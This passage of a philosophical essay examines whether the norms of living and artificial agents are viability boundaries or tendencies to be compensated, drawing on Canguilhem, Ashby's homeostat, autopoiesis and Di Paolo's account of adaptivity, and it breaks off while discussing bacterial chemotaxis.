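# Norms in living and artificial agents: boundaries not to be crossed and tendencies to be compensated

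## What it means for something to go well or badly for an agent

A bacterium can fail to swim towards higher concentrations of sugar, and if it keeps failing, it starves. A planet, by contrast, cannot fail to follow its orbit. If astronomers find a planet somewhere unexpected, they correct their calculation or look for a mass they had overlooked, rather than conclude that the planet did badly. *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran and Egbert, 2013) distinguishes actions from events partly because an action can be good or bad, adaptive or maladaptive, while an event just happens.

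A bacterium can fail by standards that do not apply to a planet. Where do these standards come from? They may be boundaries, which are values of vital quantities such as temperature or stored energy that the organism must not cross. Or they may lie at least partly in tendencies, which are the directions and rates of drift in those quantities that the organism has to counteract.

Both questions belong to the philosophy of biology and to artificial life, the field that studies living processes by building models of them. In these fields, something can be an agent without being able to think. Barandiaran and Egbert use a definition in which an agent is a system that sustains its own organisation and adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings according to norms established by its own conditions of survival. A bacterium meets this definition.

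### Norms, and whose norms they are

A norm is a standard by which a state or an action counts as better or worse, or as a success or a failure. It need not be written down, and it is not an average. If every fish in a polluted lake has a damaged liver, the damage is typical in that lake but still bad for the fish. Georges Canguilhem, the French philosopher and physician whose work on health and disease underlies much of this literature, rejected the statistical notion of the normal for this sort of reason. Before him, the neurologist Kurt Goldstein had taken the individual organism as the standard for what is normal.

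A norm is derived when it comes from a designer, a user or an observer. A coffee machine that heats water but no longer pumps it is broken because its makers designed it, and its owner bought it, to make coffee. The same machine is fine for a sculptor who wants only the casing, and no fact about the pump or the heating element makes either standard the right one. A dog with failing kidneys, however, is sick even if its owner stops caring about it or wants it dead. The norm it fails to meet is intrinsic, since it seems to come from the way the dog itself is organised. Barandiaran and Egbert wrote in 2013 that the norms of artificial systems had so far all been derived.

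Canguilhem also distinguished establishing norms from following them. He held that judging a fact against a norm is secondary to the activity that establishes the norm, and that life is an activity of this more basic kind. A room thermostat only follows a norm. It switches the heating on when the room falls below 20°C, but nothing about the thermostat makes 20°C the right temperature. A bacterium both establishes and follows norms. Its metabolism, the network of chemical reactions by which it builds and repairs itself, establishes a norm by making sugar good for it, and the bacterium follows that norm when it swims towards sugar. The norm still holds when the bacterium swims the wrong way, because it needs the sugar just as much.

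Canguilhem meant more by "establishing" than this chemical example conveys. *Georges Canguilhem on Sex Determination* traces his claim that what gets defined as normal results from living things constantly choosing and preferring. The word "choice" is at best a stretch for a bacterium, and the modellers who took up his distinction have mostly kept its structure without his vocabulary.

### From "is" to "ought"

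Any attempt to find norms in nature faces a problem that David Hume raised in the eighteenth century. Statements about what a thing is or does, however many there are, do not entail a statement about what it ought to do. A complete description of the bacterium would cover its flagella, the sugar around it and every reaction inside it, but would not include the claim that it should have turned left.

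Barandiaran and Egbert find the start of an answer in Immanuel Kant, who looked for norms in the conditions that make a thing possible rather than in how it happens to behave. Their example is the norm against lying. People often lie, so the norm does not describe their behaviour. But if everybody lied all the time, nobody could communicate by speech. Truthfulness has a standing that a mere regularity lacks, because communication by speech depends on it.

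The same reasoning applies to organisms. A bacterium exists only while certain conditions hold, including a supply of energy and an intact membrane, and its own activity has to keep restoring them. It must therefore do certain things to go on existing, and its behaviour at any moment either contributes to its survival or does not. This is not true of the planet, because its existence does not depend on anything it does.

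Hans Jonas, a twentieth-century German philosopher, described life in a way that makes the second step plausible. A rock persists because its matter stays in place, whereas an organism keeps its form while constantly exchanging matter with its surroundings. In a letter included in *Didactic Letters to Lore Jonas, 1944*, he called life "an organizing form which has itself for a goal". Kant had already called a living thing an "organised and self-organising being", and *With Kant, Beyond Kant* points out that present-day theorists often cite this phrase as the forerunner of their own view.

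The "must" in this argument is conditional. The bacterium must do certain things if it is to survive, and philosophers dispute whether that amounts to an "ought". Marcos (2023), in *The Concept of Organism in the Philosophy of Hans Jonas*, criticises Jonas's version of this argument because it attributes "freedom" to organisms and leaves out reproduction. The omission matters here because a salmon that dies after spawning has not obviously failed at anything.

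### Past selection or present self-maintenance

Many philosophers of biology would instead trace norms to natural selection. Larry Wright proposed an early version of this idea in the 1970s. On his definition, the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. This seems to let an effect bring about its own cause. Ruth Millikan and others solved the problem by separating cause and effect across generations. An animal has a heart today because its ancestors' hearts pumped blood, which helped those ancestors leave offspring. On the resulting view, called the selected-effect account, the function of a trait is the effect for which natural selection favoured earlier instances of the trait, and a trait malfunctions when it fails to produce that effect.

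The account distinguishes functions from side effects well. A heart also adds to an animal's weight, and selection explains why pumping is its function and adding weight is not. The account's best-known competitor, the causal-role account, does worse on this point. *Rethinking Biological Functions* describes a function on that account as any causal role that a trait plays within a complex system, which makes it hard to say that a trait ought to play a role it does not play.

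A consequence that Millikan accepted makes it doubtful that past selection explains why things go badly for an organism now. If an exact, molecule-for-molecule double of an animal came together by accident, it would have no ancestors, so on her account its heart would have no function and could not malfunction. Yet if its heart stopped, the double would die just as the original would. Christensen and Bickhard conclude in *The Process Dynamics of Normative Function* that the selected-effect account makes functions epiphenomenal, meaning that having or lacking one makes no causal difference to the system. Defenders of the account answer that only history can separate what a trait is for from what it is accidentally useful for. This answer has some force when the question is what hearts are for, but much less when it is whether an animal is in trouble now.

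Christensen and Bickhard also accuse the selected-effect account of inconsistency. They argue that selection can favour a mutation only if the mutation is useful to the organism that carries it, and that "useful" is already a normative word, so selection cannot be the original source of norms. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a selected-effect theorist can reply that selection needs only a difference in the number of offspring, which is a causal fact, and that "useful" is shorthand for that difference.

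Their point that failures come in degrees is harder to answer. A monkey whose heart stops dies, but a mildly shortsighted one may only miss some fruit and lose some social standing, or lose nothing at all if it learns to rely on its hearing and stays close to the group. On the selected-effect account, both defects are just departures from what selection favoured. One could add the strength of past selection pressure to the account, but that would measure how much the defect harmed the monkey's ancestors, not how much it harms this monkey.

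Christensen and Bickhard therefore look for the standard in the organism as it is now. Their view is one of a family called the organisational account. They start by comparing a rock with a cell. Once magma has cooled into rock, the bonds between its molecules hold on their own, and splitting the rock produces two smaller rocks. A cell stays in one piece only by taking in energy and using it to rebuild itself, and if it is split at an arbitrary point, it will usually collapse into its chemical constituents. They call a system autonomous if it works in this way to produce the conditions of its own existence, and whatever contributes to that work is useful to the system.

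They analyse the work as a web of processes. Suppose that a system consists of three processes, each of which needs what the other two produce and can run only while they stay within certain ranges. A dysfunction is an unmet requirement, and it is more serious the more the rest of the system depends on that requirement. When the heart stops, cells no longer receive nutrients, and everything in the body depends on the cells, whereas poor eyesight directly affects only the coordination of sight and movement. Calf muscles help to move blood through the legs, which is why passengers who sit still on a long flight risk clots. On this analysis, that contribution counts whether or not selection ever favoured calf muscles for it.

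Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, give the idea a stricter form. Their starting point is a candle flame. The flame keeps the temperature above the threshold for combustion, vaporises wax and draws in oxygen, and the combustion that results keeps the flame alight. They call such a circle organisational closure, and they argue that it is enough to ground a norm: the flame must do these things or cease to exist, so the conditions of its existence are the norms of its activity. It is not enough for functions. On their definition a trait has a function if it meets the following conditions:

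- it contributes to maintaining the organisation of the system;
- the organisation of the system in turn produces and maintains it;
- the system produces several distinct structures that contribute in different ways.

A heart meets all of them, but nothing in a flame does, because a flame's components all feed a single pattern and their contributions are indistinguishable.

On the organisational account, a candle flame has a norm of sorts, which many readers will take as a sign that something is wrong with the account. Christensen and Bickhard go further and count species and cities as autonomous systems. The account clearly distinguishes a bacterium from a planet, but it also attributes norms to things that aren't alive, and when we say that things go badly *for* something, we may mean more than that it is failing to maintain itself.

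The two accounts need not exclude each other. Christensen and Bickhard allow that history can help settle what a particular part is for, but deny that it is the fundamental source of norms. Barandiaran and Egbert describe the organisational view as an inversion of the historical one, because it holds that selection favours a trait for what the trait already does for the organism. The organisational account is better suited to assessing how a particular organism is faring at a particular moment, and boundaries and tendencies are both attempts to make that account exact.

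### Homeostasis, autopoiesis and a moving point

In the nineteenth century, Claude Bernard described the *milieu intérieur*, the internal environment in which an animal's cells live. In the 1920s, Walter Cannon introduced the word "homeostasis" for the coordinated processes that maintain most of the body's steady states. A homeostatic system actively keeps a variable near a value or within a range despite disturbance, as when a mammal shivers in the cold and sweats in the heat. *Biological organisation as closure of constraints* (Montévil and Mossio, 2015) notes that a thermostat exhibits homeostasis too. Finding that a system regulates a variable therefore does not show whether the norm is the system's own. The paper also cites the embryologist C. H. Waddington's proposal that living things often hold a course of change steady rather than a single value. A growing embryo, for example, would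 be in serious trouble if it stayed the same.

Autopoiesis, a term the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced in the 1970s, goes further than regulation. A system is autopoietic if its processes continually produce the components and the boundary that make those processes possible. A cell's reactions build its membrane, and the membrane keeps the reactants together. ("Boundary" here means a physical edge, not a limit on a vital quantity.) Varela later helped to found enaction, or enactivism, an approach to cognitive science that studies the mind through the activity of a living body whose continuation is at stake. On its own, autopoiesis gives a very coarse norm, since a system either keeps producing itself or does not. Ezequiel Di Paolo made room for better and worse by adding adaptivity, a system's capacity to act on tendencies before it reaches the limit.

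To state any of this exactly, modellers turn an organism's condition into a point in a space. Take an animal's stores of food and water and put one on each axis of a graph. The animal is then a point in the plane, and the point moves as the animal eats, drinks and uses up its stores. With more quantities (the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called the vital ones essential variables) the space has more dimensions, but the idea is the same. The point has a position, which gives the present values, and a velocity, which gives the direction and rate of their change. In a simple case one can write

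$$\dot{x} = g(x, p) + u$$

where $x$ is the position, $\dot{x}$ the velocity and $p$ the state of the surroundings. The term $g$ is the tendency, the change that would occur if nothing counteracted it, and $u$ is the compensation, the change that the organism's own regulation contributes.

An invented example shows why it matters to distinguish position, velocity and tendency. Three animals each hold 10 units of water, and each will die if it falls to 4. The first loses 1 unit an hour and has six hours left. The second loses 3 units an hour and has two hours left. The third also loses 3 units an hour but drinks 3, so its level stays the same. By position alone, the three are equally far from the limit. Their velocities differ, and the second is approaching the limit fastest. The third has zero velocity, so only its tendency to lose water shows that it has to keep drinking to stay at 10 units.

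Barandiaran and Egbert conclude from such cases that norms concern tendencies to be compensated as well as limits to be respected. The example does not prove this, since losing water quickly is bad for the second animal only because there is a level at which it dies. One could still think that the norm comes from the limit and that the velocity only indicates how urgent the situation is. It is also not always obvious whether a process belongs in $g$ or $u$. A kidney's retention of water could go in either term, depending on whether one regards it as part of the body's ordinary functioning or as a response to the loss.

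### Two senses of "constraint"

Writers on this subject often call the limits on vital quantities "viability constraints", and contrast constraints with tendencies. The same literature also uses "constraint" in a different sense, to mean a structure that channels a process.

Montévil and Mossio define a constraint in this other sense relative to a process in which A turns into B over a certain time scale. Something is a constraint on that process if it changes how the process goes, and if the features that make the difference stay unchanged while the process runs. Without blood vessels, for example, oxygen would only diffuse through the body. The vessels carry it close to every cell, and their shape stays the same while they do so. An enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, is another example. It binds to the reacting molecules, then lets go and is left unchanged. The definition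 has to specify a time scale because vessels grow and enzymes decay over longer periods.

Constraints of this kind also exist outside biology. An inclined plane channels the motion of a ball, but the ball's rolling does not help maintain the plane. In a cell, the constraints depend on one another. Enzymes channel the cell's reactions, ribosomes (the structures that assemble proteins) channel the production of enzymes, and the cell uses the products to replace parts that wear out. Montévil and Mossio call this mutual dependence a closure of constraints, which is their more precise version of the circle in the candle flame.

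A structure of this sort is an organisational constraint. It is a physical part of the organism, mostly a helpful one, and not a limit that could be overstepped. Montévil and Mossio observe that a reaction which an enzyme completes in biologically useful time might otherwise take centuries, so a constraint can make more things possible in the short run even though it only narrows the possibilities in the long run. A boundary, by contrast, is a value, such as the temperature at which a cell dies. That temperature depends on the kinds and rates of the cell's reactions, so a cell with different enzymes would have a different boundary.

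*Biological constraints as norms in evolution* (Tahar, 2022) concerns constraints that channel evolution, though its title might suggest a defence of the view that norms are boundaries. One example is the fontanelles, the gaps between the bones of an infant's skull. They are a by-product of how vertebrate skeletons develop, and in mammals they came to let the skull deform during birth. Tahar argues that such structures direct what evolution can do next and that biologists should therefore think of them as norms. One can accept or reject her argument without taking a view on whether an organism's norms are limits on its vital quantities.

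## Norms as boundaries: the viable region and the bare condition of survival

The view that an organism's norms are limits on its vital quantities owes most to W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. Ashby wanted to explain how an animal's behaviour becomes adapted to its surroundings without assuming that anything inside the animal already knows what it ought to do. He also wanted a standard for adaptive behaviour that an observer could find in the animal itself. He therefore refused to define such behaviour as responding correctly to a stimulus, because "correctly" could then only mean what the experimenter thought the animal should do.

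### Essential variables and the region of survival

Ashby started from the difference between a live horse and a dead one. Death destroys neither matter nor energy, so he looked for the difference in quantities that stay within certain limits while the animal lives. A man's hair can be cut from 4 inches to 1 inch with little effect, but if his systolic blood pressure drops from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30, he soon dies. Ashby called quantities like blood pressure essential variables. They depend closely on one another. When a rat's pulse stops, its breathing soon stops too, its temperature falls to that of the room, and bacteria multiply in its tissues.

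Ashby also proposed a way to find the essential variables. An experimenter starts members of a species off in many different conditions and watches what happens. The animal drifts back to its usual state after a large change in some variables, but after a large change in an essential variable, the deviation grows until the animal dies or otherwise turns into something very different. Ashby admitted that the line between essential and other variables is not sharp, and thought a rough ranking by importance was enough.

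If $x_i$ is the value of the $i$-th essential variable, and $a_i$ and $b_i$ are its lower and upper limits, the region of survival is

$$K = \{x : a_i \le x_i \le b_i \text{ for every } i\}$$

The animal survives as long as the point $x$ stays inside $K$, and its behaviour is adaptive if it keeps $x$ there. Ashby's standard example was a kitten in front of a fire. An inexperienced kitten may paw at the flames and burn itself, or sit too far away to get warm. An experienced cat moves closer when the fire burns low and backs away when it flares up, which keeps its skin at a moderate temperature. Shivering and building a house are adaptive by the same standard.

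Ashby saw that survival might be too narrow a standard for people. He asked whether the Roman soldier who killed Archimedes was the better adapted of the two because he survived. He did not really answer, and said that he was concerned mainly with simpler creatures.

### Ultrastability and the homeostat

A thermostat keeps a water bath within limits only if somebody has connected it properly. With one connection reversed, it heats the bath more as the bath gets hotter. Ashby wanted to know how a system could correct a fault like this by itself, since a kitten seems to do something of the kind when it learns about fires. His answer can be written as

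$$\dot{x} = f(x, s)$$

where $s$ stands for the settings of the system's own internal parameters. While $x$ stays away from certain critical values, $s$ does not change, and the system is an ordinary feedback device. When $x$ reaches a critical value, $s$ jumps to a new setting, and $x$ now moves according to a different pattern. If that pattern also carries $x$ to a critical value, $s$ jumps again. The jumps end only when the system happens on a setting that keeps $x$ away from the critical values. Ashby called such a system ultrastable. No part of it works out which setting would be right; it discards the settings that fail and keeps the first one that does not.

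Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, to test this reasoning. It first appears in his notebooks on 19 November 1946, according to the British Library (2016), which describes it as a bulky device made from military surplus parts. It had four identical units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each unit put out a current proportional to how far its magnet had swung from the centre, and the currents from all the units acted on each magnet through coils. Each unit also had a stepping switch with 25 positions, which set the strength and direction of the incoming currents' effect. Ashby took the values for these positions from a table of random numbers, and the four switches gave 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. When a magnet swung to about 45°, a relay closed and the unit's switch stepped from one position to the next until the magnet came back.

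In one trial, a single unit fed its current back into itself, and the operator reversed the connection. The magnet ran away from the centre and passed the critical angle, and the switch moved to a new position, which happened to work. The operator reversed the connection again, and this time three positions failed before the fourth brought the magnet back. In another trial, the operator joined two magnets with a light glass fibre, a complication that Ashby had not thought of when he built the machine. The system became unstable and went through new settings until it reached ones that worked. When the operator removed the fibre, the system became unstable again, because the new settings worked only with the fibre in place.

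In a passage that Principia Cybernetica Web reproduces, Ashby compared the homeostat with an automatic pilot whose connections to the ailerons are reversed. The automatic pilot would make every roll worse until the plane crashed, whereas the homeostat would make a deviation worse only until the growing deviation changed its settings.

Ashby thought living things also work this way, and cited an experiment by the zoologist H. S. Jennings on *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal. Jennings sent a stream of carmine grains at it. The animal bent aside, then briefly reversed the beating of its cilia, then contracted into its tube, and finally broke loose and swam off. This resembles a search through settings that stops when the trouble stops. But *Stentor* usually tried its reactions in the same order, from mildest to most drastic, whereas the homeostat's settings came in random order. Ashby also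 had to assume that *Stentor* contains parameters that jump at critical values. The experiment fits his theory but gives it little independent support.

The homeostat's relay responded to how far a magnet had swung, not how fast. However quickly a magnet moved away from the centre, the machine searched for new settings only when the magnet reached the critical angle, which acted as a boundary.

### "Do not cross the boundary"

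Later modellers kept Ashby's region but often left out the rest of his framework. Barandiaran and Egbert summarize the resulting norm as "do not cross the boundary". The usual picture is again the graph of food and water stores, now with the combinations the animal can survive shaded. The animal does well if the curve it traces stays in the shaded area.

In *The dynamics of adaptive behavior* (1997), Randall Beer, who studies simulated agents, used this picture to define adaptive behaviour. On his definition, what an animal does is adaptive only while it keeps the animal's curve inside the "viability constraint", which is the boundary of the shaded area. Jean-Pierre Aubin's viability theory gives some of these ideas a detailed mathematical form.

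Beer's definition counts behaviour as adaptive if it succeeds, even by luck. An animal that wanders at random through rich pasture behaves adaptively, while one that searches skilfully in a drought and dies of thirst does not, at least from the moment its water runs out. The lecture slides of Di Paolo (2006) contain a looser definition, on which behaviour is adaptive if it contributes to keeping the essential variables within limits. The skilful animal's search can then count as adaptive, because it can contribute without being enough to keep the animal alive. But the boundary alone does not determine how to measure a contribution.

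The shaded area is often called the viable region, but the name can mislead, because an animal just inside the boundary may be losing water so fast that it will die whatever it does. "Viable region" is better kept for the states from which the system persists, which is how Barandiaran and Egbert use the term in their own model. The viable region is then smaller than the shaded area, unless the animal persists from every state in that area.

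### From self-production to a meaningful world

Autopoietic theory arrived at a similar norm without any list of essential variables. Weber and Varela (2002), in *Life after Kant*, argued against a habit that goes back to Kant, of treating purposes in organisms as something that the observer adds. For Weber and Varela, purposiveness really belongs to the organism, because a living process continually establishes its own identity and so becomes a centre of concern with a perspective of its own. Ezequiel Di Paolo reconstructed their argument in 2005, in roughly these steps:

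1. By producing itself, an organism sets a norm, which is that its self-production should continue.
2. The organism evaluates its encounters with the world by this norm.
3. Therefore the organism makes sense of its world: things in it are good or bad from the organism's own point of view.

A sugar molecule, for example, is food only in relation to a bacterium whose metabolism can use it. If the argument works, the sugar has that significance for the bacterium itself, not just for a biologist observing it.

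The claim that self-production sets a norm is close to the organisational account and has the same strengths and weaknesses. Di Paolo objects to the claim that the organism evaluates its encounters. Self-production (autopoiesis) does not come in degrees, so the norm it sets can only separate what the system survives from what destroys it.

Two walkers are near a cliff, one a metre from the edge and the other a hundred metres away, and neither can see or feel where the edge is. The ground holds both equally well. An observer can tell that the first walker is in danger, but if all that matters is whether a walker has fallen, the two do not yet differ. They differ only once one of them falls, and by then it is too late for that walker to do anything about it.

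A system with nothing beyond bare self-production is in the same position as these walkers. Its only norm is that its organisation stays intact, so no encounter it survives is worse than any other. An encounter that destroys its organisation is bad, but the system no longer exists to evaluate it. The system therefore never registers anything as bad for it. Self-production alone does not imply that organisms evaluate their encounters, and without that claim, the conclusion that they make sense of their world does not follow either.

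A system can conserve something without regulating it, so autopoiesis does not by itself include the missing capacity, even though Maturana and Varela described an autopoietic system as a homeostatic one that keeps its own organisation constant. A simple cell's membrane might happen to hold together at any acidity between pH 5 and pH 8. If the water around it became more acidic, going from pH 7 to pH 6, the cell would conserve its organisation without responding to the change, and it would not respond at pH 5.1 either. An actively homeostatic cell would have a process that responds to the falling pH and works against it, for instance by pumping out protons. Both cells may live equally long in a mild pond, even though only the second compensates for changes in acidity.

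Self-production can make things good or bad for an organism without making the organism sensitive to the difference. A defender of Weber and Varela could reply that "evaluates" doesn't require sensitivity, because the system's fate is the evaluation. But then a candle flame evaluates a draught by going out, and the argument would show that flames make sense of their world. Di Paolo later added sensitivity to the account under the name of adaptivity.

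### Better and worse inside the region

Ashby's region and the autopoietic norm both divide states into permitted and forbidden ones. Barrett, in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, calls norms of this kind purely proscriptive because they only rule out whatever is incompatible with the system's persistence. Under such norms, all states that meet the conditions of survival are equally good, so a well-fed dog and a thin, thirsty one are doing equally well as long as both are within their limits. Barrett doubts that such a norm could account for enjoyment, creativity or growth.

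Some of this was deliberate. Barrett explains that Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch chose a proscriptive norm in *The Embodied Mind* (1991), one of the founding books of enactivism, because they rejected the idea that evolution drives organisms towards an optimum. Their choice has some merit. A camel with 90 litres of water in its body is not obviously worse off than one with 95, and a theory that ranked every state above or below every other would imply faults where there are none. But the thin, thirsty dog does seem to be worse off, and a theory of norms should be able to account for that.

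One way to recover degrees of safety is to measure how far the animal is from the boundary. Suppose that animal A has 3 units of food and 10 units of water above its lethal limits, and animal B has 10 of food and 2 of water. A's nearest limit is 3 units away and B's is 2, so A seems safer. If we measure water in units half the size, A has 20 units of water to spare and B has 4. The nearest limits are then 3 and 4 units away, so B seems safer, although neither animal has changed. Distance from a boundary gives a ranking only if food and water have a common unit. The obvious one is the time left before the animal reaches the limit, but calculating it requires knowing how fast the animal is using up its food and water.

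Ashby used a different graded measure, the amount by which a regulatory mechanism narrows the limits within which a variable stays. He took this as an objective sign of how adapted the mechanism is. The measure can show that one animal sweats more effectively than another, but not that an animal is better off at one temperature than at another when both are within the limits. It therefore does not answer Barrett's complaint about states.

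### Failures that an organism survives

Barandiaran and Egbert argue that treating norms as boundaries makes it hard to account for recovery. A sick animal may recover, and a tired one usually does. In both cases, something seems to go wrong and then be put right. If the boundary is rigid, so that crossing it means death, every failure is final and an animal that recovers never failed. If the boundary is flexible, something has to determine how flexible it is. The food-and-water diagram in their paper includes a curve that leaves the shaded area and returns several times, although an animal outside the area is supposed to die. They ask whether such a curve is possible.

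Ashby's work is less open to this charge than the models that followed it. He held that the critical values at which an ultrastable system changes its settings must lie closer to the normal state than the limits of life do, because otherwise the animal would die before it could change anything. The homeostat crossed its critical angle, failed several times and recovered. His account of blood sugar has the same structure. By his figures, glucose should not fall below about 0.06 per cent, or the tissues will be starved of their main source of energy. At about 0.07 per cent, the adrenal glands already begin to secrete adrenaline, which makes the liver release more glucose. A person at 0.065 per cent has passed the threshold for secreting adrenaline but not the one for starving the tissues, so the body can still reverse the failure.

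The more convincing reason to count 0.07 per cent as a norm is that a concentration at that level and falling will soon reach one that does damage, though this relies on where the concentration is heading as well as on where it is. The other reason is that the body starts to respond at 0.07 per cent, but this takes the standard from the behaviour it is supposed to judge. If a patient's glands were damaged and responded only at 0.04 per cent, then 0.04 would be that patient's norm, and the glands would count as working perfectly.

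A stricter defence keeps the lethal limit as the only norm and explains illness as a loss of safety margin. A dog with a bad infection is still alive, but a cold night or a missed meal that it would normally survive might now kill it. On this view, illness is bad because it lets smaller disturbances kill the animal, and recovery is good because it restores the margin. I suspect this is the best explanation of many illnesses available to someone who believes only in boundaries. It works less well for a pampered pet's sprained paw, which hardly changes the animal's chances of dying but still seems to be something wrong with it. The explanation also relies on dynamics, because how much disturbance an animal can survive depends on how quickly its body can respond.

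### Who draws the limits

The modeller usually sets the boundary in a model. Barandiaran and Egbert divide earlier models into two groups. In the first, the modeller fixes the limits in advance and studies how behaviour keeps the variables within them. In the second, the limits arise from a simulated metabolism, but the model contains no behaviour that responds to them. The norm in the first group seems derived rather than intrinsic, since a simulated animal that must keep its food above 2 units must do so because a programmer chose that number.

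Beer knew that this was a simplification, and called the separation of an animal's behaviour from its viability constraint "fundamentally somewhat artificial". He defended it as a division of labour. Anyone willing to take the animal's existence for granted, at least for the time being, can treat the limits as given and ask what behaviour would keep the animal within them. This seems right for Beer's questions. Someone who wants to know how an insect coordinates its legs on the way to food does not first need a theory of why starvation is bad for insects. Barandiaran and Egbert also accept the separation as a reasonable simplification for studying behaviour, but it cannot be used to explain where the norm comes from, because anyone who adopts it has already assumed the norm.

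A more ambitious reply is that a modeller can write down a limit without having invented it. Barandiaran and Egbert give the example of a cell that bursts above 57°C because its reactions then produce waste faster than the cell can get rid of it. An experimenter who heats a series of such cells and records 57°C has discovered a fact about their chemistry, so the limit comes from the organism even though it is put into the model from outside. Ashby's procedure for finding essential variables is similar.

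Šekrst (2026), in *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition*, argues that Ashby's essential variables already supply internal norms. Critics had complained that early cybernetics reduced purpose to feedback and outward behaviour. Šekrst replies that in Ashby's systems a deviation past a threshold triggers a reorganisation from within, whatever is happening outside. That is true, but it is also true of the homeostat, whose critical angle depended on how Ashby had built the relay, so a threshold can operate inside a system and still come from its designer. Because Šekrst defines norms by what they trigger and leaves their origin open, her reply shows that Ashby's systems regulate themselves by internal thresholds, but not that those thresholds originate in the systems themselves.

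Even a limit that follows from the physics of a simulated cell may be in the wrong place. Barandiaran and Egbert make this criticism of their own earlier models, in which a simulated protocell, a simplified cell, died when its catalysts ran out completely or its membrane burst. A real organism usually loses its viability earlier, when its parts start to break down faster than it can replace them. Its membrane may still be intact and its reactions still running at that point, but it will die unless its surroundings change.

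## Norms as tendencies: adaptivity and the regulation of rates in organisms

Di Paolo introduced adaptivity in 2005 to supply a sensitivity to better and worse that self-production alone lacks. His definition is a natural starting point for the view that norms lie partly in tendencies, although it refers to a boundary.

### The definition, clause by clause

On Di Paolo's definition, an adaptive system is able, "in some circumstances", to adjust both its own condition and the way it interacts with its surroundings. When its state is "sufficiently close" to the boundary of viability, the system distinguishes tendencies that approach the boundary from those that recede from it, and acts on them accordingly. It thereby brings approaching tendencies nearer to receding ones or turns them into receding ones, and so prevents its future states from reaching the boundary with an "outward velocity".

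A hypothetical bacterium illustrates what these clauses require. It holds 6 units of energy, dies when it has 2 left, and uses 1 unit a minute. The sugar around it supplies 0.4 units a minute, so its store falls by 0.6 units a minute, and at this rate it will die in just under seven minutes. It could regulate its own state by growing more slowly, or its relation to the environment by swimming elsewhere.

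The phrase "in some circumstances" allows for the capacity to fail. If there is no sugar within reach, the bacterium starves however well it searches, but it is still an adaptive system. Beer's definition, on which behaviour is adaptive only while it succeeds, doesn't allow for such failure.

The bacterium must also distinguish the two kinds of tendency, which means acting differently when things are getting worse than when they are getting better. A bacterium that always swam at random would sometimes reach sugar, but it would not meet Di Paolo's requirement that the improvement happen "as a consequence" of distinguishing the tendencies.

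The last clause of the definition covers both slowing a decline and reversing it. If the bacterium reaches water that supplies 0.8 units a minute, its store falls by only 0.2 a minute and it has twenty minutes left. Its store rises if the water supplies 1.3. By Di Paolo's wording, both are changes in the right direction, but the smaller one only postpones death. If we take the definition literally, slowing the decline satisfies it only if the bacterium then stops the decline before its store reaches 2.

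Di Paolo concludes that for a bacterium with this capacity, sugar is useful as food, and the direction in which it becomes more concentrated is useful too. Swimming that way is, in some circumstances, the right thing to do.

### Robustness, monitoring and breakdown

Robustness is the range of disturbances that a system can survive, whether or not it responds to them. Suppose a second bacterium stores 60 units of energy and never changes its behaviour. In water without sugar it lives for 58 minutes, while the first lives for 4 minutes unless it finds food. The second may well survive more famines, so adaptivity differs from the ability to stay alive. But only the first responds differently to rising and falling sugar, which is the difference that matters to Di Paolo.

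He therefore holds that an adaptive system monitors itself, meaning that some process in the system must run differently depending on which way the system is heading. This does not require an inner observer or a stored picture of the boundary. Barandiaran and Moreno (2008), in *Adaptivity*, argue that an adaptive system also needs a regulatory subsystem that is partly decoupled from the processes it regulates, so that it can switch between different ways of running them. They do not count a robot as adaptive if it compensates for disturbances only because a person steers it by remote control, since the adaptivity then belongs to the person.

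Adaptivity makes failure a matter of degree. Di Paolo treats a breakdown as a negative tendency, a movement towards the boundary, and measures its severity by the resources the organism needs to offset it, such as time and energy. If the first bacterium can offset its loss with a short swim, the breakdown is mild. If it has to build new proteins to take up a different sugar, the breakdown is more serious, and if nothing it can do would be enough, the breakdown is fatal. An organism can recover from most breakdowns, which the all-or-nothing norm of self-production could not accommodate. Severity also depends on the organism's equipment, so the same shortage is worse for a bacterium that has lost its flagella, which seems right. It is less clear that the measure covers a pet's sprained paw, which takes energy to heal but does not obviously drive any vital quantity towards a limit.

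There can also be neutral zones, where an organism's regulation does not distinguish one tendency from another. If the bacterium responds to changes in its store only below 20 units, a fall from 50 to 40 is neither good nor bad from its own point of view, though an observer may still say that the fall has reduced its safety margin. On Di Paolo's account, then, an organism's norms distinguish only between tendencies that its regulation treats differently.

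Regulation can also respond to other regulation instead of to danger. Suppose that the bacterium breaks down a reserve when its intake drops, and that a second process makes more sugar-transporting proteins while the first is running. The second process responds only to the first, so it starts even when the first has started by mistake. This lets an organism act to reduce the strain of its own regulation, much as a person who is tired of shivering looks for a coat. But the later processes in a chain like this may have little connection to the boundary that the first one helps the organism avoid.

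### What the definition leaves open

Di Paolo does not specify how close is "sufficiently close". Distance from a boundary depends on the choice of units, and the time left before death already depends on the tendency. If a state instead counts as close enough when regulation begins, then regulation could never begin too late.

It is also unclear over what period to measure a tendency. A sleeping animal loses water all night and replaces it in the morning, so whether it is approaching dehydration depends on whether one looks at an hour or a day. Tendencies that the organism fully compensates are another difficulty, because the organism is then not approaching the boundary. A mammal that holds its temperature at 37°C by sweating fits the definition only if "will approach" means "would approach if the animal stopped sweating".

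The definition also leaves open whether the organism must detect a tendency or only offset it. The word "distinguished" suggests that the organism must detect the tendency. But a cell in which acid speeds up the pump that removes acid could offset a drift without any part of the cell responding to the drift itself. The pump alone might meet Di Paolo's demand for monitoring, while Barandiaran and Moreno would want something that regulates the pump. Studies of real organisms give examples of both detecting and offsetting.

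### How bacteria detect a change

Bacteria that swim towards food would have difficulty finding its direction by comparing concentrations at their two ends. Macnab and Koshland (1972), in *The Gradient-Sensing Mechanism in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, calculated that in a gradient to which bacteria respond strongly, the concentration at the two ends of a cell 2 micrometres long differs by only about 1 part in 10,000. At a concentration of 1 micromolar, a small volume near one end of the cell would contain about 60 molecules, and chance would change that number by about 8 either way, so random variation would usually hide the difference between the ends.

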